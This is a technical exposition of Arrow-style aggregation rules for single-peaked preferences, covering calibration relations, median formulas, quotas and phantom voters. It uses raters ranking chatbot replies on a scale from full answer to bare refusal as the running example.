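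If a coalition has the power to rank the left reply of a pair above the right one, that power carries over to any pair further right on the reply scale, including pairs where only one of the two replies is different. For example, a coalition that is semi-decisive for 2 over 4 is decisive for 2 over 5, 3 over 4, 3 over 5 and 4 over 5. Power for 1 over 2 therefore carries over to all nine other pairs, and power for 4 over 5 carries over to none.

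This direction makes sense because 1 over 2 is the hardest pair for the left reply to win. The groups of supporters are nested, so the full answer has at least as many supporters against the partial answer as against the answer with warnings. A coalition that can make the full answer beat the answer with warnings can therefore also make it beat the partial answer.

### All the rules for finitely many options

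*Arrow's Possibility Theorem for one-dimensional single-peaked preferences* (Ehlers and Storcken, 2008) describes the Arrovian rules on a continuous scale. For finitely many options and strict rankings, a simpler description follows directly from the lemma and the nested groups of the previous section. It lists, for each pair of options, every coalition that makes the rule rank the left option above the right one when its members, and no one else, prefer the left one. By IIA, these lists fully describe any rule that never produces a tie.

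> Suppose each individual may hold any strict single-peaked ranking of finitely many options. The lists define an Arrovian rule with strict collective rankings if and only if every list contains the whole group but not the empty coalition, and these two conditions hold whenever options a, b and c lie in that order from left to right:
> (i) If a coalition is on the list for (a, b), then it and every coalition that contains it are on the list for (a, c).
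> (ii) If a coalition is on the list for (a, c), then it and every coalition that contains it are on the list for (b, c).

The lemma shows that the conditions are necessary. A coalition on the list for (a, b) is semi-decisive for a over b, and so decisive for a over c. Any coalition that contains it also gets a above c, because the smaller coalition already suffices. The step from (a, c) to (b, c) works the same way. The requirement about the whole group and the empty coalition is weak Pareto.

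The conditions are also sufficient, because the groups are nested. If the rule puts a above b, the supporters of a over b are on the list for (a, b). Everyone in that group also supports a over c, so the supporters of a over c are on the list for (a, c), and the rule puts a above c. By the same reasoning, if the rule puts a above c, it also puts b above c. The only possible collective rankings of the three options are therefore a-b-c, b-a-c, b-c-a and c-b-a. The rule never produces a cycle, and its collective ranking is single-peaked.

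For example, three raters A, B and C could use these lists for the first three replies:

| Pair | Coalitions that put the left reply on top |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | all three raters |
| 1 and 3 | A with at least one other rater |
| 2 and 3 | A alone, or any two or more raters |

Suppose A ranks the options 1-2-3 while B and C rank them 3-2-1. A alone can put 2 above 3 but needs help to put 1 above anything, so the result is 2-3-1. A is decisive for 2 over 3 but not for 1 over 2 or 1 over 3, so power doesn't spread back along the chain.

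Swapping the lists for (1, 2) and (2, 3) can make the rule produce a cycle. Suppose A ranks the options 1-2-3 and B and C rank them 2-3-1. A alone is now enough to put 1 above 2 in the group ranking, all three raters put 2 above 3, and B and C put 3 above 1 because no one joins A in ranking 1 above 3.

An Arrovian rule can therefore favour the middle of the scale, as the lists in the table do, but not both ends over the middle. A developer who requires two-thirds support to rank a full answer above a bare refusal must require at least two-thirds to rank a full answer above an answer with warnings.

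Even two raters, A and B, have many such rules to choose from. Each list already contains the coalition of both raters, so a rule is determined by which pairs each rater can win alone for the left reply. A's pairs define a ranking in which the left reply is above the right one if A can win the pair this way, and below it otherwise. The two conditions make this ranking single-peaked, and every single-peaked ranking meets them. The reply scale has 16 single-peaked rankings, so there are 16 choices for A and 16 for B, which gives 256 rules. Two of these are dictatorships, and by Arrow's theorem they are the only rules left on the full domain.

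The result changes only slightly for rules that can declare ties. Semi-decisiveness requires only a tie, so a coalition that gets a at least tied with b must also get a strictly above c. Likewise, a coalition that gets a at least tied with c must get b strictly above c. As before, this also applies to every coalition that contains the original one. Majority rule violates this in the earlier example of an even split between 1-2-3 and 2-3-1, where it ties reply 1 with both 2 and 3.

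### Rules that punish support

The two conditions allow some strange rules. Suppose the lists for (1, 3) and (2, 3) contain every coalition that includes A, while the list for (1, 2) contains only A alone and all three raters together. Both conditions hold. If A and B rank the replies 1-2-3 and C ranks them 3-2-1, the collective ranking is 2-1-3, because the coalition of A and B is not on the list for (1, 2). If B switches to 2-1-3, A becomes the only supporter of 1 over 2, and the collective ranking becomes 1-2-3. B's moving reply 1 down has put it in first place, so a rater in B's position whose true favourite is reply 1 can get it ranked first by pretending to prefer reply 2. The rule isn't a dictatorship, but only because A loses when exactly one other rater agrees that reply 1 is better than reply 2.

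*Monotonicity* excludes such rules. It requires that if the collective ranking puts x above y, and someone switches from preferring y to preferring x, then x stays above y. Weak Pareto and IIA imply monotonicity on the full domain, because Arrow's chain of moves returns to the pair it started from. A coalition that is semi-decisive for x over y is therefore decisive for x over y, so extra support for x cannot hurt x. On a line, the chain never returns to the original pair, so the lemma gives larger coalitions power over pairs further right but does not establish what they can do on the original pair.

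The lemma still limits where this anomaly can occur. Suppose a coalition can put the left option of some pair on top, but a particular larger coalition cannot. Then the larger coalition can do so on every pair further right, and the smaller one cannot do so on any pair further left. The anomaly can therefore recur only on pairs that lie strictly inside one another, such as (1, 5) and (2, 4). For any two coalitions, it can affect at most two of the ten pairs on the reply scale.

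Neutrality removes the problem. It makes the lists for (a, b) and (a, c) identical, so a coalition that contains a successful one must succeed on the same pair. It also rules out ties, since a tie between a and b would put a strictly above c when the same people prefer a to c, and neutrality requires the same result for both pairs. This is why Duggan can characterise majority rule on a line without May's condition of positive responsiveness.

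### The general theory and its assumptions

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe's theory covers both Arrow's theorem and the results for a line. In their paper *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation* (2010), individuals and the group answer the same yes-or-no questions, and some combinations of answers are contradictory. For rankings, the questions have the form "Is x above y?". A *critical family* is a contradictory set of answers that becomes consistent if any one answer is removed.

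The rule assigns each answer a set of winning coalitions. Nehring and Puppe prove that a monotone rule always gives consistent answers if and only if it has the *Intersection Property*, which means that for any choice of winning coalitions, one for each answer in a critical family, at least one person belongs to all of them. If nobody did, each person could support all but one of the answers, and the group would adopt the whole family, which is contradictory.

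When any strict ranking is possible, "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a" form a critical family of three. On a line they do not, because no single-peaked ranking contains both "a above b" and "c above a". Every coalition that can put a above b must therefore share a member with every coalition that can put c above a. For monotone rules, this is equivalent to the list for (a, b) being contained in the list for (a, c).

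In general, if one answer implies another, perhaps with the help of further answers, every coalition that wins for the first also wins for the second. On the full domain, "a above b" implies "a above c" only with the help of "b above c", and chains of such implications connect every answer to every other. All answers then have the same winning coalitions, and the critical families of three force a dictatorship. On a line, "a above b" implies "a above c" without any help, and no chain of implications leads back from "a above c" to "a above b".

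Nehring and Puppe show in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice* that the line belongs to a larger class of cases in which every critical family has exactly two members. Respecting implications between single answers is enough in these cases and no others. This means that whenever one answer implies another, every coalition that wins for the first must also win for the second.

*Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property* (Puppe and Slinko, 2018) applies this result to sets of strict rankings. Such a set is a *Condorcet domain* if majority rule never produces a cycle on it, and it is *closed* if it also contains the majority ranking of every odd-sized group. The single-peaked rankings on a fixed axis form a closed Condorcet domain. On any closed Condorcet domain, the monotone Arrovian rules are exactly those whose winning coalitions respect implication, meaning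 that if every ranking in the domain that puts x above y also puts z above w, a coalition that wins for x over y must also win for z over w. Choosing the top option of the collective ranking is strategy-proof, because monotonicity prevents the kind of manipulation that was open to B.

The results rest on different assumptions:

| Result | Individual rankings | Collective ranking | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
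| Ehlers and Storcken's lemma | Single-peaked | May contain ties | Not assumed |
| Lists for finitely many options | Strict and single-peaked | Strict | Not assumed |
| Nehring and Puppe's theory | Any finite set of consistent answers | From the same set | Assumed |
| Puppe and Slinko's result | Any closed Condorcet domain of strict rankings | From the same domain | Assumed |

Some of these differences have little effect on a line. Nehring and Puppe, like Puppe and Slinko, use unanimity instead of weak Pareto. Unanimity requires the rule to adopt any ranking that everyone holds. Together with IIA, it implies weak Pareto on strict rankings. Requiring the collective ranking to be single-peaked excludes no rule that avoids ties, because the lists already guarantee a single-peaked ranking.

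Monotonicity, however, excludes some rules, including the one under which support for B counted against B. Nehring and Puppe defend the assumption as "extremely natural" and doubt that other rules have any practical use. They also say that no comparably simple description is known in general for rules that may violate it. The lists provide such a description for strict single-peaked rankings. Someone choosing a rule for actual raters loses nothing by requiring monotonicity, but anyone claiming to have found every Arrovian rule cannot assume it.

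### Median graphs

Puppe and Slinko also describe closed Condorcet domains geometrically. One ranking lies *between* two others if it agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. If each ranking in the domain is drawn as a point, and two points are connected when no other ranking in the domain lies between them, the result is always a *median graph*. In such a graph, for any three points, exactly one point lies on a shortest path between each pair. Conversely, every finite median graph arises from some closed Condorcet domain. For three people, the median point of their rankings is the majority ranking.

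With three options on a line, the graph is a chain: a-b-c, b-a-c, b-c-a, c-b-a. With four options, the chain has a square in the middle, formed by 2-3-1-4, 2-3-4-1, 3-2-4-1 and 3-2-1-4. The square explains why the majority ranking in the earlier example matched none of the raters' rankings. The raters held 1-2-3-4, 2-3-4-1 and 3-2-1-4. The first is at one end of the chain, and the other two are at opposite corners of the square. The median is the majority ranking, 2-3-1-4, which is the corner where the chain from 1-2-3-4 meets the square.

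Nehring and Puppe consider options on an arbitrary connected network, where each person prefers an option to any that lie beyond it on a shortest path from their favourite. If the network stays connected whenever any one option is removed, as a ring does, every monotone Arrovian rule is dictatorial, even if the collective ranking does not have to be single-peaked. Rules under which nobody controls any pair alone exist only if the network is a line.

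Suppose the chatbot could also reply with a clarifying question, which branched off from the partial answer. A rater whose favourite is the partial answer could then rank reply 2, reply 4 and the question in any order. Arrow's theorem applies to those three replies, so with even this single branch, one rater would dictate their order.

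## All the Arrovian rules on a continuous scale

With two raters and strict rankings, an Arrovian rule on the reply scale can be described by one single-peaked ranking per rater. Each ranking shows the pairs in which that rater alone can make the left reply win. Ehlers and Storcken found a similar description for any number of people on a continuous scale, with one ranking for each coalition. The economist John Weymark suggested the problem to them, and they circulated their solution in 2002 and published it in 2008.

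Suppose the raters now set a caution level, which can be any real number, instead of ranking five replies. Higher levels are more cautious and less helpful. Each rater's ranking is single-peaked but may contain ties, since a rater whose peak is 4 may like 3 and 5 equally. Anyone who ranks levels by distance from a favourite has such a tie at every distance, so a theory that allowed only strict rankings would leave out the most natural case.

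For n raters, the theorem is as follows.

A rule on single-peaked rankings of the real line is Arrovian if and only if it comes from a tie-breaking rule and a monotone collection of 2ⁿ strictly quasi-concave rankings, one for each coalition. In the empty coalition's ranking, levels further right are always better, and the whole group's ranking is the reverse.

A ranking is strictly quasi-concave if, of any three options on the scale, the middle one is never worst or tied for worst. Monotonicity here is a condition on the collection, which the next part explains.

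### Calibration relations

For any coalition S, suppose all its members want to go as far left as possible and everyone else wants to go as far right as possible. The two sides then disagree about every pair of levels. Ehlers and Storcken call the resulting collective ranking a *calibration relation*, which we can write as Q(S).

On the whole real line, nobody with a single-peaked ranking always prefers the level further left, because such a person would have no favourite. But IIA lets us consider three levels at a time. For any three levels a < b < c, we can give the members of S a peak at a and everyone else a peak at c, so that they rank these levels as they would in the maximal conflict. The collective ranking of the three is then transitive. Since this holds for any three levels, Q(S) is a ranking.

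Under majority rule with three raters, for example, Q(S) ranks the left one of any two levels higher if S has two or three members, and the right one higher if S has one or none. Other rules have calibration relations that rise to an intermediate level and then fall.

The one-directional lemma from the previous section implies that every calibration relation is strictly quasi-concave. Suppose b lies between a and c, and Q(S) ranks b last of the three levels or tied for last. Then Q(S) ranks both a and c at least as high as b. Because a is at least as high as b, S is semi-decisive for a over b and, by the lemma, decisive for a over c. Because c is at least as high as b, the rest of the group is semi-decisive for c over b and, by the lemma, decisive for c over a. The collective ranking would then have to put a above c and c above a, which is a contradiction.

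The lemma also connects the calibration relations of different coalitions. Let T contain S, and let a lie to the left of b.

- If Q(S) puts a at least as high as b, then Q(T) puts a strictly above every level to the right of b, and it puts every level between a and b strictly above b.
- If Q(T) puts b at least as high as a, then Q(S) puts b strictly above every level to the left of a, and it puts every level between a and b strictly above a.

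A collection with these two properties is monotone. Under the conditions, we never compare the two coalitions on exactly the same pair, because applying the lemma always shifts one option along the scale. Since the scale is continuous, this shift can be as small as we like.

A strictly quasi-concave ranking of the real line improves from both sides towards a single point, which may be −∞ or +∞. The *calibration point* of S is this point for Q(S). It measures how far left S can pull the group when everyone else pulls right. It is −∞ for the whole group and +∞ for the empty coalition.

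Adding members to a coalition never moves its calibration point to the right. Suppose it did, so that T contains S but has its calibration point further to the right. Choose a, b and c, from left to right, between the two points. They lie to the right of S's point, so Q(S) puts a above b, and monotonicity then requires Q(T) to put a above c. But all three lie to the left of T's point, so Q(T) must also put c above a, which is a contradiction.

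### The collective favourite point

Calibration relations describe extreme disagreements, but they also determine the collective ranking between peaks that are spread along the scale. Let Sₖ be the set of the first k raters when they are ordered by peak from left to right, with S₀ empty. Between the second and third peaks, the raters in S₂ want to move left and all the others want to move right. Their rankings on this stretch are the same as when S₂ is in maximal conflict with the rest, so by IIA the collective ranking there is the same as Q(S₂). Likewise, the collective ranking between the kth peak and the next is the same as Q(Sₖ). To the left of all the peaks everyone wants to move right, and to the right of them everyone wants to move left.

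As we move along the scale to the right, we pass more peaks, so the coalition that wants to go back left grows and its calibration point moves left. The group wants to keep moving right as long as this point is still ahead. The place where the direction changes has a simple formula:

The collective favourite point is the median of the n individual peaks and the n + 1 calibration points of S₀, S₁, ..., Sₙ.

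To check the formula, take a level x that is not one of these numbers, and suppose t raters have peaks to its left. If the calibration point of Sₜ lies to the right of x, so do those of all the smaller coalitions in the chain. These t + 1 calibration points and the n − t peaks to the right of x make up n + 1 of the 2n + 1 numbers, so the median is also to the right. If the calibration point of Sₜ lies to the left of x, so do those of all the larger coalitions in the chain. These n − t + 1 calibration points and the t peaks to the left of x again make up n + 1 numbers, so the median is to the left. The group therefore always prefers to move from x towards the median.

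Ten raters form 1,024 coalitions, each with its own calibration point, but any one profile uses only 11 of these points. Which 11 depends on the order of the raters' peaks, and this is how a rule can give some raters more influence than others.

An older formula by Hervé Moulin gives the same number. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) explains it for social choice functions. Each coalition has a parameter, and adding members never moves it to the right. For each coalition, the formula takes the parameter or the rightmost member's peak, whichever is further right. It then chooses the leftmost of these values. If the parameters are the calibration points, only the coalitions in the chain affect the result, because among coalitions with the same rightmost member, the one that includes everybody to that member's left has the leftmost calibration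 point.

### Two cases with numbers

Suppose rater A is a dictator and there are two other raters, B and C. Every coalition that includes A then has its calibration point at −∞, and every other coalition has it at +∞. If B's peak is 2, A's is 4 and C's is 9, the chain is the empty coalition, B alone, A and B, and all three. The four calibration points and three peaks are −∞, −∞, 2, 4, 9, +∞ and +∞, and their median is A's peak, 4. If A's peak moves to 10, it becomes the highest, and the chain contains three coalitions without A. The numbers are then −∞, 2, 9, 10, +∞, +∞ and +∞, and their median is again A's peak, now 10.

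Suppose a rule for two raters has a built-in compromise at 5, and either rater can bring the group to that point by pulling left alone. If A's peak is 2 and B's is 7, the five numbers are −∞, 2, 5, 7 and +∞, and their median, 5, is the collective favourite. Moulin's formula gives the same result. The larger of A's peak and calibration point is 5, the larger of B's is 7, and both raters together give 7, so the leftmost value is 5.

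| Peak of A | Peak of B | Calibration point of A alone | Calibration point of B alone | Collective favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The group chooses the fixed point only when it lies between the two peaks. If both raters want less than 5 or both want more, the group chooses the peak nearer to 5. In the last two rows, B can pull the group further left than A can, so exchanging the raters' peaks changes the result and the rule is not anonymous. The next section covers the anonymous rules.

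### The comparisons that stay open

When two levels lie on the same side of the collective favourite point, the nearer one ranks higher. To compare levels on opposite sides, we need the calibration relations. Let a lie to the left of b, let S be the set of raters who strictly prefer a to b, and let T be the set of raters who are indifferent between them.

| Condition | Collective ranking |
|---|---|
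| Q(S) puts a at least as high as some level between a and b, or puts some level to the left of a at least as high as b | a above b |
| Q(S and T together) puts b at least as high as some level between a and b, or puts some level to the right of b at least as high as a | b above a |
| Neither | The tie-breaking rule decides |

Monotonicity ensures that the first two conditions never hold together. The conditions involve a third level because the lemma never extends a coalition's power back to the pair it started from.

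The *tie-breaking rule* takes the raters' rankings of a and b and returns a ranking of the two, which may be a tie. The rule may differ from one pair of levels to another. To satisfy IIA, it must not depend on how the raters rank anything else.

In the case with peaks 2 and 7, suppose both raters rank levels by distance from their own peaks, and each one's calibration relation ranks levels by distance from 5. Rater A prefers 3 to 6, and B prefers 6 to 3. The group ranks 6 above 3 because 6 is nearer to 5. The raters also disagree about 4 and 6, which are equally far from 5, so the tie-breaking rule determines their order. In this profile, the rule applies to exactly the pairs of levels that are equally far from 5.

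These free choices cannot break transitivity, although the ties that majority rule produces after an even split can. When the calibration relations leave a pair open, every level between the two is collectively better than both, and every level outside them is worse than both. For the open pair 4 and 6, all the levels between them rank above both, and levels such as 3.9 and 6.1 rank below both. So 4 and 6 are direct neighbours in the collective ranking, and we can put either one first or tie them without changing how they compare with anything else. No level can belong to two open pairs in the same profile, so one tie never forces another.

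Ehlers and Storcken prove this with the nested groups that made majority rule transitive. Let a, b and c lie in this order from left to right. They need only show that if the group puts a at least as high as b, it must put a strictly above c, and that the same holds with left and right exchanged. Everyone who likes a at least as much as b strictly prefers a to c, so the coalition behind a is at least as large against c as against b. If the calibration relations put a above b, then by monotonicity they also put a above c. If the tie-breaking rule decided between a and b, the pair was open, so the ranking Q(S and T together) must put a above every level between b and c. By monotonicity, the calibration relations then put a above c, so the tie-breaking rule does not apply to that pair.

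Le Breton and Weymark explain that this freedom exists because Arrow's conditions don't require *continuity*, which roughly means that levels very close together have almost the same place in the ranking. If the collective ranking were continuous at a and at b, any open pair would have to be tied. Without continuity, the rule may rank one of the two above the other.

Open pairs can also arise when someone whose preference would have mattered is indifferent. If a dictator with peak 4 likes 3 and 5 equally, the calibration relations don't determine how the rule ranks that pair. The rule could declare a tie, prefer the more cautious level or let a second rater choose.

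The previous section described rules on a finite scale under which gaining a supporter could hurt an option. On a continuous scale, this can happen only in tie-breaking. If the calibration relations put a above b, they still do when more people come to prefer a. A rule with three raters could still put 4 above 6 when only A prefers 4 and then reverse the order when B joins A, if the tie-breaking rule decides the pair both times. Arrow's conditions allow this, but it is easy to avoid by breaking ties sensibly.

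### Collective rankings without a best option

Every rater has a favourite level, but the group may not. The collective ranking is always strictly quasi-concave, which on a continuous scale is slightly weaker than single-peaked. The point where the collective ranking turns from rising to falling must be better than everything on at least one side of it, but levels on the other side may beat it.

Ehlers and Storcken give an example that we can move to the point 5. Let a level x have the score x − 5 if it is at most 5, and 1/(x − 5) if it is greater than 5, and rank levels by score. Scores rise to zero at 5, are arbitrarily large just above 5, and then fall as x increases. So 5.5 is better than 6, and 5.25 is better still. Every level above 5 is better than 5 itself, but none is the best, because there is always a better one closer to 5. Still, of any three levels, the middle one is never worst.

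Someone who wanted to be more cautious than 5, but by as little as possible, would have such a ranking. No rater may hold it, since it has no peak, but it can be the calibration relation of A alone and of B alone. If the raters' peaks are 2 and 7, the collective ranking matches it between those peaks. The median formula gives 5, yet the group prefers 5.01 to 5 and 5.001 to 5.01. The rule satisfies weak Pareto and IIA but leaves the raters with no best level to adopt.

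On a continuous scale, a strictly quasi-concave ranking can fail to be single-peaked only if it has no best level. Suppose it has a best level p. No other level can tie with p, because any level between the two would then have to rank above at least one of them, which is impossible if both are best. Of two levels on the same side of p, the nearer one lies between p and the further one, so it must rank above at least one of them. It cannot rank above p, so it ranks above the further one. The ranking is therefore single-peaked with its peak at p.

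The problem can arise only if the median is one of the calibration points. If the median is only a rater's peak, the collective ranking is single-peaked. A rule's designer can avoid the problem by choosing calibration relations that are single-peaked or that favour one direction throughout, as those of majority rule and dictatorships do. Restricting the levels to a grid would also avoid it. In the example, if only hundredths were available, the best level would be 5.01.

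This gap separates Arrovian rankings from the social choice functions in Moulin's formula. Those functions always return an option, and their underlying rankings are single-peaked. As Ehlers and Storcken point out, the functions therefore correspond to only some of the Arrovian rules.

### Where the theorem holds

Le Breton and Weymark state the theorem for any interval with more than one point. This covers the whole real line, open intervals, and compact intervals such as all the levels from 0 to 10 with both ends included. The theorem relies on there always being another level between any two. On an interval that includes its ends, the extreme rankings in a maximal conflict are single-peaked, with their peaks at the ends.

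The theorem also holds if everyone must rank levels solely by distance from a peak. These symmetric preferences form a much smaller domain, and a smaller domain can allow more rules, but this one does not. The proofs use only rankings of two or three levels at a time, and symmetric preferences can produce all the rankings needed. To rank b first, a second and c last, for example, a rater needs a peak nearer to b than to a and nearer to a than to c. Such a peak always exists because b lies between a and c.

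*On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) shows that restricting single-peaked preferences to symmetric ones makes more social choice functions strategy-proof, including versions of Moulin's rules with jumps. The Arrovian result still holds under this restriction, so assuming that raters care only about distance from their peaks does not avoid it.

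The theorem also shows how far we can widen the domain for majority rule. With an odd number of raters, at least three, majority rule stays transitive if everyone may hold any strictly quasi-concave ranking. Ehlers and Storcken prove that it does not stay transitive on any larger domain. Suppose it stayed transitive when raters could also hold some ranking R that puts the middle one of three levels last or tied for last. If we fix one rater's ranking at R, majority rule becomes a rule for the others that still satisfies weak Pareto and IIA. If half of the others always prefer the level further left and half prefer the level further right, their votes cancel out and the collective ranking is R. R would then be a calibration relation of an Arrovian rule, which is impossible because all such relations are strictly quasi-concave and R is not.

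### A topological condition

*A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (Fang, 2026) uses geometry to study single-peaked preferences and replaces Arrow's conditions with three others. There are finitely many options, rankings may contain ties, and the collective ranking must belong to the same domain as the individual ones. *Unanimity* requires the group to adopt any ranking that everyone holds, and *anonymity* has its usual meaning. *Face-monotonicity* requires that if raters replace some of their strict preferences with ties, the collective ranking may also replace strict preferences with ties but may not gain or reverse any.

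Fang motivates face-monotonicity with a Borda count that breaks ties in a fixed order. Three raters rank the replies 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, and the top two replies in the collective ranking go on to a final vote. Each reply gets three points, so the fixed order puts 1 and 2 through. If the first rater is in fact indifferent between 1 and 2 and reports it, replies 1, 2 and 3 get 2.5, 3.5 and 3 points, so 2 and 3 go through. Reply 3 is the first rater's least favourite, so this rater does better by pretending to prefer 1 to 2.

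The geometric part of the argument represents rankings as pieces of a shape, which for three options is a circle. The six strict rankings are arcs of the circle, and the six rankings with exactly one tie are the points where neighbouring arcs meet. Fang excludes total indifference, which has no place on the circle. With n options, the rankings form a sphere of dimension n − 2.

A rule that satisfies the three conditions yields a continuous way of averaging points on the shape. The average doesn't depend on the order of the points, and the average of several copies of one point is that point. Shmuel Weinberger proved in 2004 that a finite shape allows this only if each of its connected parts is *contractible*, meaning that it can shrink to a point within itself. A line segment is contractible, but a circle or sphere is not. Fang concludes that no rule satisfies all three conditions when every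 ranking except total indifference is possible.

If the three options lie on an axis, single-peakedness removes the two strict rankings that put the middle option last and the ranking that ties the two outer options above it. The circle becomes an arc, which is contractible. Fang proves that the shape is also contractible for any larger number of options. The domain here is wider than Ehlers and Storcken's because it allows ties anywhere, as long as preferences never rise as one moves away from the top option along the axis. For example, a rater may put reply 1 first and tie replies 2 and 3, even though the middle reply is then tied for last.

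Fang also constructs a rule for three options. It numbers the nine remaining rankings from 1 to 9 along the arc and selects the ranking at the median of the raters' numbers. If the number of raters is even, the rule first adds a 5, which stands for the ranking with the middle option first and the other two tied. For two raters who hold 1-2-3 and 2-3-1, the profile on which majority rule failed, this puts reply 2 first and ties the other two.

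On strict rankings, the rule satisfies IIA, and for an odd number of raters it is majority rule. But it violates IIA once raters may report ties. Suppose one rater puts reply 1 first and ties 2 and 3, another ranks them 1-2-3, and a third ranks them 3-2-1. The median is 1-2-3, so the group ranks reply 2 above reply 3. If the first rater moves reply 1 to the bottom and leaves 2 and 3 tied, the median becomes that rater's new ranking. The group then ties 2 and 3, even though no rater has changed how they rank those two replies against each other.

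Majority rule violates face-monotonicity. If one rater ranks the replies 1-2-3 and two rank them 2-1-3, majority rule puts reply 2 above reply 1. If those two become indifferent between replies 1 and 2, majority rule follows the only rater who still has a preference and puts reply 1 above reply 2, whereas Fang's rule ties them. Majority rule's ranking seems better here, since nobody objects to it. Face-monotonicity removes a reason to exaggerate, but it can also stop a group from following the only member with a preference.

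For more than three options, Fang leaves open whether any rule satisfies the three conditions on single-peaked rankings. Contractibility is necessary, but nobody has shown that it is sufficient for a finite number of options. The reply scale has five options, so the theorem neither rules out such a rule for it nor provides one.

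## Treating individuals alike: fixed voters, quotas and medians

On a continuous scale, an Arrovian rule can have a separate calibration relation for each coalition. With ten raters, anonymity reduces the number of these relations from 1,024 to 11, because only a coalition's size, from zero to ten, can then matter. Weak Pareto determines the relations for sizes zero and ten, which leaves nine to choose, one fewer than the number of raters.

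Ehlers and Storcken show that these nine rankings work like the ballots of nine extra voters whose preferences never change. Apart from how it breaks ties, an anonymous Arrovian rule is majority voting among the n individuals and n − 1 such *fixed voters*. Le Breton and Weymark call them phantom voters, a name they take from a 1983 article by Border and Jordan.

### Quotas

The reason is easiest to see from the lists of coalitions that describe the Arrovian rules for finitely many options and strict rankings. Under anonymity, a list that contains one coalition contains all others of the same size. If extra support never hurts an option, each list comes down to a single number, the *quota*. The left option ranks above the right one if and only if at least that many individuals prefer it. The earlier conditions on the lists become a condition on the quotas:

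> Every quota lies between 1 and n. Whenever a, b and c lie in that order from left to right, the quota for (a, b) is at least as high as the quota for (a, c), which is at least as high as the quota for (b, c).

Some sensible-looking quotas violate this condition. Suppose a developer requires more votes for bigger steps. With five raters, three votes put a full answer above an answer with warnings, or an answer with warnings above a bare refusal, but four are needed to put a full answer above a bare refusal. If three raters rank the replies 1-2-3-4-5 and two rank them 5-4-3-2-1, reply 1 beats reply 2 and reply 2 beats reply 5. But reply 1 has only three of the four votes it needs against reply 5, so reply 5 beats reply 1, which creates a cycle.

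Anonymity alone allows rules under which gaining a supporter can lower a reply's rank. With three raters and three replies, a rule could put reply 1 above reply 2 when exactly one rater or all three prefer it, but not when two do. If the rule puts the left reply first in each of the other two pairs whenever at least one rater prefers it, the rule is anonymous and Arrovian. The rest of this section does not consider such rules.

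### From quotas to fixed voters

Suppose we add n − 1 fixed voters with strict single-peaked rankings to the n raters. There are then 2n − 1 voters, so n votes form a majority. If f of the fixed voters prefer the left reply of a pair, that reply needs n − f votes from the raters to win. Majority voting with fixed voters is therefore a quota rule, with the quota n − f.

We can also construct fixed voters from quotas. Number the fixed voters from 1 to n − 1, and let voter j prefer the left reply of a pair exactly when the pair's quota is at most n − j. If voter j prefers a to b, the quota for (a, b) is at most n − j. The quota for (a, c) is no higher, so voter j also prefers a to c, and by the same reasoning b to c. Each fixed voter therefore has a single-peaked ranking. If the quota for a pair is q, voters 1 to n − q prefer the left reply, so the left reply needs exactly q raters to win.

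Le Breton and Weymark explain why these rules satisfy Arrow's conditions. Each comparison of two options counts only preferences between them, so the rules satisfy IIA. They satisfy weak Pareto because the raters outnumber the fixed voters, so a unanimous panel always wins. The count also ignores who cast which vote.

Fixed voters also solve the problem that an even number of raters caused for majority rule, because the total number of voters is odd. Weymark reports that Black solved this problem by giving one member the power to break ties. A fixed voter can break ties without giving any rater a privilege. When the number of raters is odd, half of the fixed voters can always prefer the reply further left and the other half the reply further right. Their votes cancel out, which leaves simple majority rule.

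Of the 256 Arrovian rules without ties for two raters on the reply scale, 16 are anonymous, one for each single-peaked ranking that the rule's fixed voter could have.

On a continuous scale, fixed voters can create ties. In the earlier case with peaks at 2 and 7, the raters disagree about levels 4 and 6, and a fixed voter who ranks levels by distance from 5 is indifferent, so majority voting ties the two levels. A different rule could put the more cautious level first in every such tie and still satisfy weak Pareto, IIA and anonymity. Ehlers and Storcken therefore point out that majority voting with fixed voters is not the only kind of rule that meets these three conditions. To rule out the others, we also have to require that majority voting settles the pairs that the calibration relations leave open.

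### Five raters and a lean towards caution

Suppose five raters have the favourites 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, and their full rankings are these:

| Rater | Ranking |
|---|---|
| A | 1-2-3-4-5 |
| B | 2-1-3-4-5 |
| C | 2-3-1-4-5 |
| D | 4-3-5-2-1 |
| E | 5-4-3-2-1 |

Simple majority rule puts reply 2 first. Now suppose that the more helpful reply of any pair needs four votes to rank higher. Replies 2 and 3 each get only three votes against reply 4, so reply 4 ranks above both. It ranks above reply 1 for the same reason, and above reply 5 because everyone except E prefers it. Reply 4, the explained refusal, therefore comes first, although only one rater likes it best.

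The same result follows from adding four fixed voters, one who always prefers the more helpful reply and three who always prefer the more cautious one. The nine favourites are then 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and their median is 4. Other quotas give other results:

| Votes the more helpful reply needs | Fixed voters at the helpful end | Fixed voters at the cautious end | Collective ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
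| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1-2-3-4-5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2-1-3-4-5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2-3-1-4-5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4-3-5-2-1 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 5-4-3-2-1 |

If every pair has the same quota k, the reply ranked first is always the kth favourite from the left. Reply 3 can't be ranked first here because it is nobody's favourite.

Counting fixed voters also shows how strongly a rule favors one side. One helpful and one cautious fixed voter cancel out, so requiring four votes out of five for the more helpful reply is equivalent to adding two fixed votes for the more cautious one and taking a simple majority. With 100 raters, requiring 67 votes for the more helpful reply is equivalent to adding 33 cautious votes. A developer who considers a two-thirds requirement modest might hesitate to add those 33 votes, even though the two rules are identical.

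A lean can also apply to just one reply. Suppose a full answer needs four votes against any other reply, and three votes decide all other pairs. These quotas satisfy the condition. Of the four fixed voters, one always prefers the more helpful reply, two always prefer the more cautious one, and one has the ranking 2-3-4-5-1. The collective ranking becomes 2-3-4-5-1. The answer with warnings still comes first, but the full answer drops below the bare refusal, even though three of the five raters prefer the full answer.

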